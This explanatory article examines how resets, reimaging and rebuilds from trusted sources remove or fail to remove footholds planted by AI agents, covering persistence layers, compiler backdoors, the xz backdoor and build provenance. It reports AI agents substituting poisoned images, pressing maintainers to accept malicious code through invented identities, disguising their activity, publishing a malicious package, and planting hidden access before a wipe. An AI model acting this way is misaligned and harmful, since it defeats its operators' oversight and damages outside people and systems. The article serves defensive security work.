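# Resetting and rebuilding infrastructure to remove footholds planted by AI agents

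## Footholds, resets and the claim that one erases the other

Resetting a computer system that someone may have tampered with means discarding its present state and starting again from an earlier state or from a copy kept elsewhere, rather than finding and undoing each change. Organisations have long done this against human intruders and malicious software, and a newer use is against AI agents. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools to run commands, edit files, write code and call on other services. With this access, it can leave a foothold, such as a hidden account or a flaw in a program, for itself or another agent to use later. This is already a practical problem. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI regained internet access they were not supposed to have, through a software server that the company had just rebuilt, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the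 road ahead* (2026).

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as holding a database or delivering web pages. A container is a partly isolated compartment on a server where one program runs with its own files and settings. Both can start from an image, a stored file that contains the operating system, the programs and their settings. A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a system that a user or program may enter. A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that turns source code, the text that programmers and now agents write, into finished programs and images.

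An untrusted agent is an AI system that acts through tools and may work against its operator's wishes, either because of its training or because someone has misled it. A foothold is anything left in a system that gives later access or control, such as an account, a program or a stolen key. A planted vulnerability is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into code or configuration, and anyone who knows of it can use it later. Below, "plant" means either a foothold or a planted vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists the methods for keeping a foothold under "persistence". Its definition covers techniques that keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". A competent attacker has therefore already planned for a restart or a password change.

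A reset discards a running system's current state and starts again from a defined earlier or external state. Re-provisioning is more thorough, because the operator creates new machines, accounts and settings from written definitions instead of repairing the old ones. The argument for either is that the operator may not know what an attacker has planted, or whether a system is compromised at all. In *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter on how Google's engineers recover from attacks, Perry, O’Connor and colleagues give the example of malware found on three systems. The attacker may have installed other kinds that nobody has found, so they usually advise reinstalling from known good images, although deleting only the known malware is tempting when the systems are important and hard to rebuild. *SI-14 Non-persistence*, a security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology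 (NIST), makes a similar point about routine resets. An organisation that refreshes its systems periodically need not first establish whether they have been compromised, which is often hard to do.

### Where a plant can live

How much a reset removes depends on where the foothold is. The table covers the simplest common reset, reimaging, which wipes one server's disk and writes a fresh copy of the image onto it.

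| Where the plant lives | What it could be | What removes it | Does reimaging one server remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory | A program that exists only while the machine is on | A restart | Yes |
| Disk | A hidden local account, an added start-up program | A fresh installation | Yes |
| Image | The same account, inside the stored file | A new image from clean parts | No, it brings the plant back |
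| Source code and build pipeline | A planted vulnerability, an altered build tool | Correcting the code or tool, then rebuilding | No |
| Accounts and keys | An account in the company's central directory, a copied key | Deleting the account, replacing the key | No |
| Stored data | An altered database record, a contaminated backup | Checking the data or restoring an older copy | No, if the operator keeps the data |
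| Firmware | Altered low-level code in the machine's components | Rewriting the firmware or replacing the part | Usually not |
| Outside services | An account with a cloud provider | Cancelling access at that provider | No |
| Agent memory and settings | A stored instruction that later agents read | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin | No, if the operator keeps the store |
| Model weights | A trained-in behaviour that a certain input sets off | A known good version of the model | No |

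The upper rows are familiar from ordinary computer security. Firmware belongs with them, since MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial equipment lists replacing firmware as a way for attackers to keep their access. The last two rows are specific to AI. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) calls such a foothold durable if it survives clearing the agent's current context, the text the model is working from at that moment. In Matsuoka's scheme, each location needs its own remedy. For example, replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place, and deleting the email that carried an instruction leaves the instruction in the agent's memory if the agent has already saved it there.

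The evidence is stronger for the agent settings row than for the weights row. Matsuoka describes a real attack in May 2026 in which malware, spread through about 323 public software packages, hid in the start-up settings of coding agents. Researchers have built hidden behaviours into weights in the laboratory, but Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of one in a released model in the sources reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

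### The agent on the staff and the intruder from outside

Most advice on resets assumes an attacker who came in from outside, but an agent that an organisation employs is already inside. This concern is now on the field's general agenda. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked threat models of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell security services for AI, so the ranking calls for some caution, though the existence of the problem is hardly in doubt.

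An employed agent has legitimate write access, while intruders have to break in before they can change anything, and their changes tend to look out of place. A weakness planted by an agent can arrive as ordinary work, pass the same review as everyone else's and end up in the code from which the next rebuild starts. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats this as one of several routes to serious harm, in which the model inserts security weaknesses that later models would find easily and staff would not. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this model would do so, because planting such weaknesses would probably take much strategic thinking or many attempts, and the company saw no sign of consistent goals that would drive them. If the model did put a vulnerability into code, Anthropic thought the most likely reason was to get past a technical obstacle in some other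 task. A later agent could still use a shortcut left in the code as easily as a deliberate plant. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, backdoors for future models remained on Anthropic's list, by then one of eight routes.

Many copies of an agent also run at once. If an operator resets one machine, copies on other machines carry on, and any of them may be able to use what the first one left behind. Perry and colleagues describe a similar danger with a human attacker. A team rebuilds six compromised systems without knowing how the attack began, and the attacker, watching from a seventh, sees them go offline and may start destroying whatever is still within reach. An agent that reads system logs as part of its work could get the same warning. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*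 (2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent with administrator access finds discussion of a coming system wipe while analysing logs. The risky behaviour being tested for is creating a hidden way back in, clearing the traces and submitting a normal report. The scenario is not evidence of how often models behave this way.

The foothold can be a running copy of the agent. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness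 to grow substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to the stronger models of late 2026.

Most intruders want something fairly soon, but a foothold planted by an AI agent may lie unused for months until another copy needs it. Matsuoka points out that whoever plants a foothold need not be the one who benefits from it, and that the two need not cooperate. A long delay is a problem for operators who rely on restoring an earlier state. Perry and colleagues warn that if an intrusion goes unnoticed for long enough, the operator may already have overwritten the oldest safe backup.

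The most basic difference between an intruder and an employed agent is the access each has after a reset. A successful reset removes the intruder's access. The agent gets a new machine and new credentials from its operator because it has work to do, so it loses only the access it had beyond its job. The agent is worse off in one respect, because intruders keep their notes on their own systems, which the reset does not affect. An agent with no store outside the organisation retains information about a foothold it planted earlier only if the organisation's own systems still hold it, in a memory file, a message or the agent's weights. Clearing these could leave a foothold that nobody remembers, which would still be dangerous if it were of the kind Anthropic describes, easy for a later model to discover again.

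### The argument in five premises

The claim that a reset erases footholds can take the form of an argument:

1. Everything planted lies inside what the reset replaces.
2. The source of the rebuild is clean.
3. No credential or privilege from before the reset works after it.
4. What the operator carries over contains no plant.
5. The agent cannot get back in and finish before the next reset.

Therefore planted footholds are useless.

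The second premise concerns the trusted source, meaning the code, images, keys and build tools that the operator rebuilds from and assumes to be clean. The fourth concerns carried-over state, meaning whatever the operator deliberately keeps across the reset, such as databases, agent memory and model weights. A foothold in a retained database would also break the first premise, but it helps to separate the first and fourth premises because they need different remedies. If the first premise fails because the reset missed a neighbouring server, for example, the operator can widen the reset. Widening it won't remove a foothold from data the business needs to keep, so someone has to check that data.

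The first four premises establish that an old plant gives no access after the reset, but they do not rule out the agent making a new one the next day. The fifth premise therefore requires the interval between resets to be shorter than the total time the agent needs to regain access and achieve its goal. The claim that a plant is "useless" also applies only after the reset. If the agent uses the plant on the day it makes it, the plant has already served its purpose.

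Engineers have defended something close to the full claim. In VMware's *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*, Justin Smith of the cloud software company Pivotal argues that a lurking attack needs time, leaked or misused credentials, and badly configured or unpatched software, and that an operator can deny it all three. He proposes rotating credentials every few minutes or hours, "repaving" every server and application from a known good state every few hours, and repairing vulnerable software within hours of a patch. Smith admits to a bias towards Pivotal's own products. Of the five premises, rotation helps meet the third, repaving helps meet the first and assumes the second, and repair and speed together help meet the fifth. Nothing in his proposal addresses the fourth.

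NIST makes a more modest claim. The rationale for its control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, is that keeping a system in a known state for only a limited period leaves adversaries too little time to exploit its weaknesses. NIST also assumes that some percentage of attacks will succeed over a long enough period. On this reading, a reset lowers the risk, but the operator still needs other defences. This claim is more plausible because the five premises have to hold for every foothold, while the agent needs only one to survive. In a hypothetical case where a reset has a 95% chance of removing each foothold, independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten footholds remains (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

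### One server, one hidden account

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent maintains the only payroll server. On Monday the agent adds a second administrator account to the server's own list of users, under an inconspicuous name. On Friday the operator, who suspects nothing, does a routine reimage. The operator wipes the disk, writes the stored image onto it, starts the server and reconnects it to the payroll database.

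The account was stored on the disk, so the reimage removes it. If the agent planted nothing else, the first premise holds. If the agent had created the account in the company's central directory, which controls access to all the servers, the reimage would not have removed it.

The second premise holds if the image dates from before Monday and the agent could not write to it, because the server then comes back clean. If the operator made the image on Wednesday by copying the running server, the image contains the hidden account, which returns on Friday. Perry and colleagues describe the return of old weaknesses through such whole-system snapshots as a common pitfall.

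A reimage addresses the third premise only by removing the account. An administrator can read the files on a server, which often include the database password or a key to other machines. Those credentials still work on Friday evening, and the agent, or anyone it passed them to, can use them from somewhere else, so the operator has to replace them separately. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that credentials and machine identities turn a foothold into a breach, and recommends short-lived credentials.

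The fourth premise is open too, because the server reconnects to the same database, which nobody has inspected. The fifth is also open, because the agent still maintains the payroll server and can add the account again in seconds on Friday afternoon. A simple reimage satisfies the first premise for this plant, relies on the second, and leaves the other three open.

Even a reset that met all five would leave the week's damage in place. If the agent deleted salary records on Wednesday, the company needs a backup from before the deletion to restore them to the fresh server. Matsuoka likewise writes that recovery in general can keep a local deletion from becoming a lasting or organisation-wide loss, but does not undo the deletion. Leaked information is even harder to deal with. The company can cancel a stolen key, which makes every copy useless, but it cannot cancel a copied salary list.

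## Replacing machines instead of repairing them

Reimaging the payroll server was a one-off, and until that Friday the agent could log in and change anything on it. Some organisations don't let anyone change a running server. To install an update or alter a setting, they start a new machine from a new image and destroy the old one, a practice called immutable infrastructure. The first premise, that everything planted lies inside what the reset replaces, is most likely to be true under this practice, because each replacement covers a whole machine and happens as part of ordinary work.

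### From a written definition to a new machine

Engineers, or agents working for them, start by writing a text file that specifies which operating system, programs and settings each server should have and how it connects to the others. They keep this file in a version control system, which records who changed each line, when and why. In *What is immutable infrastructure?*, Badman and Robertson argue that this record speeds up the investigation of an attack. They write for IBM, which sells tools for this process, but the steps they describe are standard.

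A build tool then assembles an image from the definition. The builder can sign the image by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. Any server with the matching public key can check that code before starting the image, and the check fails if anyone has altered the image since it was signed. The check can't detect anything added before signing, so an image that contains an account an agent added before the build will still pass.

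Badman and Robertson illustrate deployment with a security update for 100 servers. Within minutes, automation tools create 100 new servers with the update installed, test them in isolation, redirect traffic to them and decommission the old ones. If something goes wrong during this process, the old servers keep running.

Once the new servers are running, nobody needs to log in to them, so the operator can switch off remote login. The operator can also make the disk read-only as an extra precaution. These servers are called "immutable" because staff replace them instead of changing them, but an attacker who breaks into one can usually still write to its memory and often to its disk, and those changes last until the next replacement.

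Destroying the old servers matters more for security than for reliability. An old server that no longer receives customers' traffic can still run an attacker's program and reach the internal network. If the update fails and the operator switches back to the old servers, anything planted on them returns to service too. Starting fresh machines from the previous image is a safer way to go back, and is how Badman and Robertson describe recovery.

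### Patching, restarting and restoring

The older remedies differ from replacement in what they leave alone and in what the operator has to know beforehand.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on a hidden account on the disk | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The vulnerable program | None | Which program has the flaw |
| Restarting | Running memory | None | Nothing |
| Restoring a backup | The disk, back to an earlier date | Removes it if the backup is older than the account | When the tampering began |
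| Replacing the machine | The whole disk and memory | Removes it if the image is clean | Nothing about the tampering |

Unlike an image built from a definition, a backup is a copy of a machine that was already in use, so it contains whatever anyone had done to that machine by then. *Survivor* (Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues, 2019) describes a Linux system that depends on choosing a snapshot from before the intrusion. The system takes regular snapshots, and when an intrusion detector raises an alarm, it restores the infected service from the last one before the first alert. It restores only the files that the service had modified, which saves a good deal of legitimate work. But it treats that snapshot as clean, which is a particular risk with an employed agent, because a foothold planted a month earlier without setting off an alarm would come back with the service.

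Chevalier and colleagues also criticise earlier recovery systems for restoring a machine with its original weakness still in place. The attacker gets in the same way again, and the system can loop between infection and recovery. Replacing a machine from an unpatched image has the same problem. They propose bringing the service back with fewer privileges until a patch is available. For example, a web server might lose permission to write to the disk, so that it still serves pages but no longer logs visitors. An operator could do something similar with a suspect agent by giving it a new machine and narrower permissions.

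### From ageing software to undetected attacks

Engineers first used planned restarts to prevent crashes. Programs that run for a long time tend to reach states their designers did not foresee and then fail, a problem engineers call software ageing. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, which does not require anyone to diagnose the fault. They suggested doing this periodically, when the server was least busy. They also derived the conditions under which a restart is worth the downtime, and described experience with the method in an AT&T system that collected billing data.

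In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) later used rejuvenation to defend computer-controlled physical systems, such as drones, against attacks. They argue that nobody can model every possible attack, and that even the best detector is useless if the attacker can modify the software while it runs. Their system therefore reloads its software from a trusted copy at set times, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. It cuts off all outside communication before reloading, and reconnects only after a safety controller has steered the drone back to a safe state. The timing depends on how long the drone can stay safe under an attacker's control, which was well under a second in their simulation.

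A protected hardware module holds the trusted copy, the clock and the switch for outside communication, so an attacker who has taken over the main software can't postpone the reload or tamper with the copy. Ordinary servers rarely have such a module. The order to replace them usually comes from another program on the network, and they often stay connected while they are being replaced.

NIST calls the general idea non-persistence. Its guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2) defines this as the technique to "generate and retain resources as needed or for a limited time". An organisation can delete sensitive information after using it, close unused network connections, and periodically refresh services, for example by reimaging, in case an attacker has compromised them while they were running. NIST lists removing malware only as a potential benefit.

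### What replacement removes, and why nobody has to find it

If an agent's plants are all on one server, replacing that server removes:

- changed files, including altered programs and weakened security settings
- added programs, whether they are on the disk or only in memory
- scheduled jobs in the server's own timetable, such as a command that runs every night
- local accounts, along with any login keys added to existing ones

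Replacing a machine removes any foothold that exists only on its disk or in its memory, however well the agent hid it. Nobody has to find the foothold first, because the new machine does not inherit the old disk or memory. Its contents depend on the image, the written definitions, the data it connects to, and the hardware and software that create and run it.

Replacing a machine does not remove an account in the central directory or a job in a central scheduler, which runs tasks across all the company's servers. The job starts again on the new machine.

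One disadvantage is the loss of evidence. If an operator destroys a server without examining it, nobody learns that it held a hidden account or which agent created the account. That agent may then keep working with the same permissions. NIST's chart of how its techniques interact shows that non-persistence can conflict with monitoring and with keeping an up-to-date picture of threats. An operator can reduce the conflict by continually sending logs to separate storage that agents cannot alter and by keeping copies of some discarded disks for inspection.

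Recent official guidance relies more on noticing what has happened. The main source in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which released a free tool for planning the removal of intruders in July 2025. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) explains that defenders describe the attacker's techniques and get a tailored plan of separate countermeasures. The tool's database holds more than 100 countermeasures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*. Jermaine Roebuck, who is responsible for threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk that organisations have struggled to choose the right steps and take them in the right order. Such a plan can cover accounts and systems that replacing machines would miss, but only for techniques that someone has recognised. Routine replacement covers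 fewer accounts and systems but also works against unrecognised techniques, so an operator has good reason to use both.

The main guidance on AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released jointly on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell developers to build in a way to return agents to known-good behaviour if the agents become unpredictable. They also want organisations to rehearse recovering from a compromised agent, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Rolling back after a warning sign is sensible, but an agent that plants a foothold and otherwise behaves normally would not trigger a rollback.

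### Beneath the operating system

A foothold survives if it is in a layer beneath the one the operator replaces, and it can often interfere with the new machine. Replacing a container leaves the operating system of the server it runs on unchanged. Replacing a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, leaves unchanged both the program that runs the simulation and the firmware in the physical components.

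FIRESTARTER is malware that infects Cisco firewalls, the devices that stand between an organisation's network and the internet, and can survive both firmware patches and restarts. CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released an analysis of it on 23 April 2026. CyberScoop reported that CISA had found it on a US federal agency's firewall after spotting suspicious connections. The attackers, who were human, had got in through two vulnerabilities before the owners installed the fixes that Cisco published in September 2025. After the fixes were installed, the attackers could still return through the malware.

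Cisco (2026) traced the malware's persistence to the base operating system, which lies beneath the firewall software. The device's shutdown and restart commands did not clear the malware. Pulling the power cord did, perhaps because the malware needed an orderly shutdown to set itself up to run again. Cisco advises against relying on this method because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. It strongly recommends reimaging the device and upgrading it to a fixed release. If a compromise is confirmed, Cisco says the owner should treat every setting as untrusted and regenerate every certificate and key.

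FIRESTARTER is strong evidence against relying on patching or restarting to remove a foothold. It is weaker evidence against replacement, which works if it includes the base operating system. The case also shows that detection can be unreliable. Cisco published a check for a process that the malware starts, but warned that the process name could change. A legitimate process with the same name also sometimes gets stuck and looks like an infection. An owner who reimages every exposed device does not need to rely on the check.

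Malware in the firmware is harder to remove, because an ordinary reimage writes only to the disk. The usual defense is a hardware root of trust, a small component that ordinary software cannot rewrite. When the computer starts, this component checks that the firmware is genuine before letting it run, and the firmware then checks the operating system. Chevalier and colleagues assume that the firmware and the core of the operating system are intact, which they consider reasonable on recent computers with a hardware root of trust. Their system would not withstand an attacker who had compromised either one.

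Firmware that passes a start-up check as genuine can still contain a vulnerability, and the check cannot catch later tampering. NIST suggests checking that a cloud server is trustworthy before starting containers on it, and again periodically while they run. A company that rents its servers has to leave much of this checking to the cloud provider.

The risk that an AI agent will leave a foothold in firmware depends on the agent's job. An agent that writes code inside a container ordinarily can't change the host's firmware without first breaking out of the container. An agent that maintains physical servers may be allowed to install firmware updates as part of its work, and reimaging a server's disk would not remove a foothold the agent had planted in the firmware.

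### The layer that creates the machines

The control layer that creates new machines stays in place when those machines are replaced. It includes the management console for virtual machines, the deployment tools and the accounts that can operate them. An attacker who controls this layer can keep access even after every server it manages has been replaced.

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by American and Canadian agencies, describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers kept access to one organisation's systems for more than 16 months. The hackers reached a web server on 11 April 2024 and copied the organisation's directory of accounts, which gave them the credentials of an outside company that managed some of its systems. They used these credentials to reach a vCenter server, which runs VMware's software for managing virtual machines, and installed malware called BRICKSTORM. They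 altered a start-up file so that the malware ran whenever the server started. BRICKSTORM also monitors itself and reinstalls itself if interrupted. The hackers kept their access until at least 3 September 2025.

Even if the organisation had replaced all its vCenter-managed servers every night, the malware on vCenter itself would have remained. The agencies warn that from vCenter the hackers can copy stored snapshots of virtual machines to extract credentials, and can create hidden virtual machines of their own. Hidden machines do not appear in the operator's definitions, so a routine that replaces only the machines defined there misses them.

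The operator can compare the running machines with the written definitions and delete any that do not match. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar check for agents, comparing those that are running with a trusted register. But an attacker who controls the management console may be able to falsify its list of running machines, so the operator needs a second source, such as records of network traffic. CISA found FIRESTARTER through such records.

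The hackers had to steal credentials to reach vCenter, but an organisation might give an infrastructure agent the same access on its first day. The agent could then put a foothold in the one place that the routine never replaces, or change the routine so that it skips a machine. This is the most serious objection to the first premise. Replacing ordinary servers more often or more thoroughly does not answer it, because whether the premise holds depends mainly on which systems the agent can write to.

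The remedy is to separate the agent's work from the power to reset machines. The agent may propose a change to a definition, but it has no account on the system that carries out the replacement. In their joint guidance, the agencies similarly want a human to approve high-impact actions such as system resets, and want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend running agents where the agents cannot write to the logs.

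The operator also has to be able to rebuild the control layer. This requires a tool outside that layer, which could be compromised too. Romagnoli and colleagues avoid an endless chain of such tools by using a hardware module that the main software cannot alter. A company could instead give a person a clean laptop and an offline copy of the definitions, provided that no agent can write to either.

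### Accounts and changes at other organisations

An operator cannot replace machines that belong to someone else. If an agent opens an account with a software supplier or gives an outside application permission to read the operator's files, that access remains after the operator has rebuilt every server it owns. The BRICKSTORM hackers used a similar connection in the other direction, reaching vCenter with an outside service provider's credentials. The operator has to find such access and cancel it one supplier at a time.

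Wiping a user's devices may not undo even a small change that an agent made on someone else's system. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a gym customer used to book classes. The assistant modified the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The assistant left no known foothold and was only pursuing the task it had been given. But wiping all of the user's devices would not have put the other customer back on the list, because the record was on the gym's system.

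## Rebuilding from a source that can be trusted

Even an operator who replaces every machine has to build the new ones from some source, and the second premise is that this source is clean. If its code, outside software, build tools or images contain a foothold, every rebuild copies the foothold onto the new machines.

### Where an agent can write

A program passes through several stages on its way from a programmer's text to a running server. An agent that writes software for a company can change the first of them, and loose permissions often let it change others:

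1. Source code and machine definitions. Changing these is the agent's job.
2. Dependencies, the packages by outside authors that the program needs. The agent can add a package or switch to another version.
3. Build scripts and test files. The scripts run commands during the build.
4. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run.
5. The build machine, where anyone with administrator access can alter a program after compiling it.
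6. The store of finished packages and images. It often includes a cache, which keeps local copies of items from outside.
7. The reference that a new machine uses to request its image, usually a name and a version label.

Reviewers concentrate on the source code. They seldom read the contents of a dependency, and hardly anyone reads compiled programs.

Many pipelines test a proposed change before anyone approves it, so its code can run even if the change is later rejected. During the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI, agents used a stolen key to alter a private code repository at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They opened a draft proposal and set off the automatic tests, which ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. The change never reached a release. If the machine that tests proposals also builds releases, a rejected change can leave a foothold there.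 Operators can avoid this by testing each proposal on a separate machine that holds no release keys and is discarded afterwards.

### A plant that appears in no source code

Malicious code planted in a compiler is especially hard to find by reading its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, and they build each new version with the previous one.

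Thompson described a compiler with two hidden rules. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password that would open any account. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both rules to the result. Once such a compiler was in use, its source code no longer needed to contain either rule. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

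An operator could therefore check every line of source code, wipe every machine and recompile everything, and the secret password would still come back. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in a processor's built-in code.

David A. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, described most fully in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The method needs a second compiler, which can be old or slow as long as it does not contain the same planted code. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler, and let X(s) be the program that compiler X produces from s.

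1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A, so that A(s) = A.
2. Compile s with T. The result, B = T(s), is a compiler that should behave as s prescribes. Its bytes differ from A's because T translates in its own way.
3. Compile s with B, and compare the result, B(s), with A.

If A is clean, A and B are both translations of the same source code, s. They behave identically, so they produce the same output when they compile s. B(s) therefore equals A(s), which is A. If A contains Thompson's rules, B still lacks them, because T, which compiled B, doesn't contain them. B(s) is then a clean compiler, so it differs from A.

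Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers, including the widely used GCC. The comparison requires that compiling the same source twice gives identical bytes. If it doesn't, a mismatch can have an innocent cause. If the organization employed the agent, the trusted compiler, T, also has to come from somewhere the agent could not write to. T could be an archived copy from before the agent's deployment, or another vendor's compiler on an isolated machine.

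A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If the agent put a flaw into s, A and B(s) both contain it and still match.

Attackers have used simpler versions of Thompson's idea. In 2015, app makers in China unknowingly used XcodeGhost, an altered copy of Apple's development tools that added malicious code to the iPhone apps they built. The attackers had to get developers to download the altered copy, but an agent that maintains a company's build tools could alter them directly.

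### What the build checks prove

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a result that is identical bit for bit. Many builds are not, because they record the time, the name of the folder or the order in which the computer listed the files. Once engineers remove these differences, two people can build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If planted code alters the build on only one machine, the results will differ. The comparison won't detect an altered source or compiler that both machines use, because the results will still match.

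Provenance is a record of which source code, instructions and build service produced a program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, grades how far an operator can rely on this record. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, so nobody can change it unnoticed. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. The third level matters most with an untrusted agent, because the agent may have written those steps. An operator can then refuse any image that lacks a valid record from the expected service, such as an image copied from a running server.

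Pinning fixes each dependency to one exact version and records its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. If someone puts a different package under the same name, the fingerprint no longer matches and the build stops. But a coding agent can usually edit the list of fingerprints, and the edit looks like routine maintenance. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the list.

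These checks establish that the output came from the stated source. A vulnerability that an agent wrote into that source passes all of them.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor is a hard case because the attacker was a legitimate maintainer. xz is a compression program included in most Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor in its library that let the holder of a specific secret key run commands on some servers through the remote login service. A contributor using the name Jia Tan added it after more than two years of useful work on the project. During that time, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overstretched original maintainer to share control.

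Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributions download to make their own packages. A build made directly from the repository did not include the backdoor.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. It had reached test versions of several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but few stable ones. The standard checks would have given mixed results:

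| Check | Result for xz 5.6.1 |
|---|---|
| Building twice from the release archive | A match, with the backdoor in both copies |
| Checking the maintainer's signature | Valid, because Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases |
| Pinning version 5.6.1 | The same backdoored archive every time |
| Staying on a version before 5.6.0 | No backdoor |
| Comparing the archive with the repository | An extra script, among many harmless generated files |
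| Requiring provenance from a hosted build service | No valid record for an archive that a person put together |

The last two checks would have made the attack harder. But Jia Tan also had write access to the repository and could have put the script there, hoping nobody would study it. An agent with permission to commit code could do the same.

### A restart that could have run the plant

At OpenAI, agents altered a stored image so that a reset could have run the code they had planted for the first time. The company's research containers got their software through Artifactory, a server that stores packages and images and keeps copies of what it fetches from outside. According to OpenAI, beginning on 9 July 2026, an agent being tested in a cybersecurity exercise exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory stored those copies. Related agents had placed their own image in an account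 on an outside storage platform, using credentials that someone had exposed on the internet.

The agent sent a request that Artifactory interpreted one way when fetching the image and another way when deciding where to store it. As a result, Artifactory fetched the agents' image and stored it under the name of a trusted image that the exercises used. The agent wanted its assigned target to run this image, which would have given the agent control of the target and let it complete the exercise.

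Any container that OpenAI created or restarted under the trusted name could then have fetched the agents' image and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any container had fetched or run the image.

Containers that were already running had started from the genuine image, so this plant could not affect them until they restarted. Restarting them all that evening as a precaution could have put the agents' image on every one. A reset can therefore activate a plant as well as remove one, and when the second premise fails, resetting may be worse than doing nothing. The operator should check the image store before restarting anything that depends on it.

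Requesting images by fingerprint instead of by name ordinarily prevents this kind of substitution. The machine that starts the container calculates the fingerprint of the image it received and refuses the image if that fingerprint does not match the one requested, regardless of the image's name in the store. This works only if the operator keeps the approved fingerprints outside the store and where agents cannot edit them.

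### Agents that put malicious code into public software

Agents have also tried to plant code in software that other organisations use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

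In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, much as the accounts around xz had done. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to Red Sky Alliance, the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt, and its proposal combined a working bug fix with a hidden program for installing malware. The proposal would therefore have passed a review that tested only whether the fix worked.

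The maintainer refused the code. AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice for stopping the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases. One agent also left accounts and files on GitHub, the public site that hosts the project, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did. Resetting AISI's own machines would not have removed those accounts or files.

AISI saw only a small number of such events, under very specific conditions, and cannot yet say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

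In another case, an agent's malicious package did reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new staff, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No package of that name existed, and the model published a malicious one so that the fictional company's systems would install it.

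Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but the registry was the real one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic later said this incident worried it most. Across the incidents, Anthropic found that Claude was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task and tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real.

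Both agents were trying to complete an exercise, so these cases are weak evidence that agents plant code to keep long-term access, but strong evidence that they are able to, including carrying out the deception involved.

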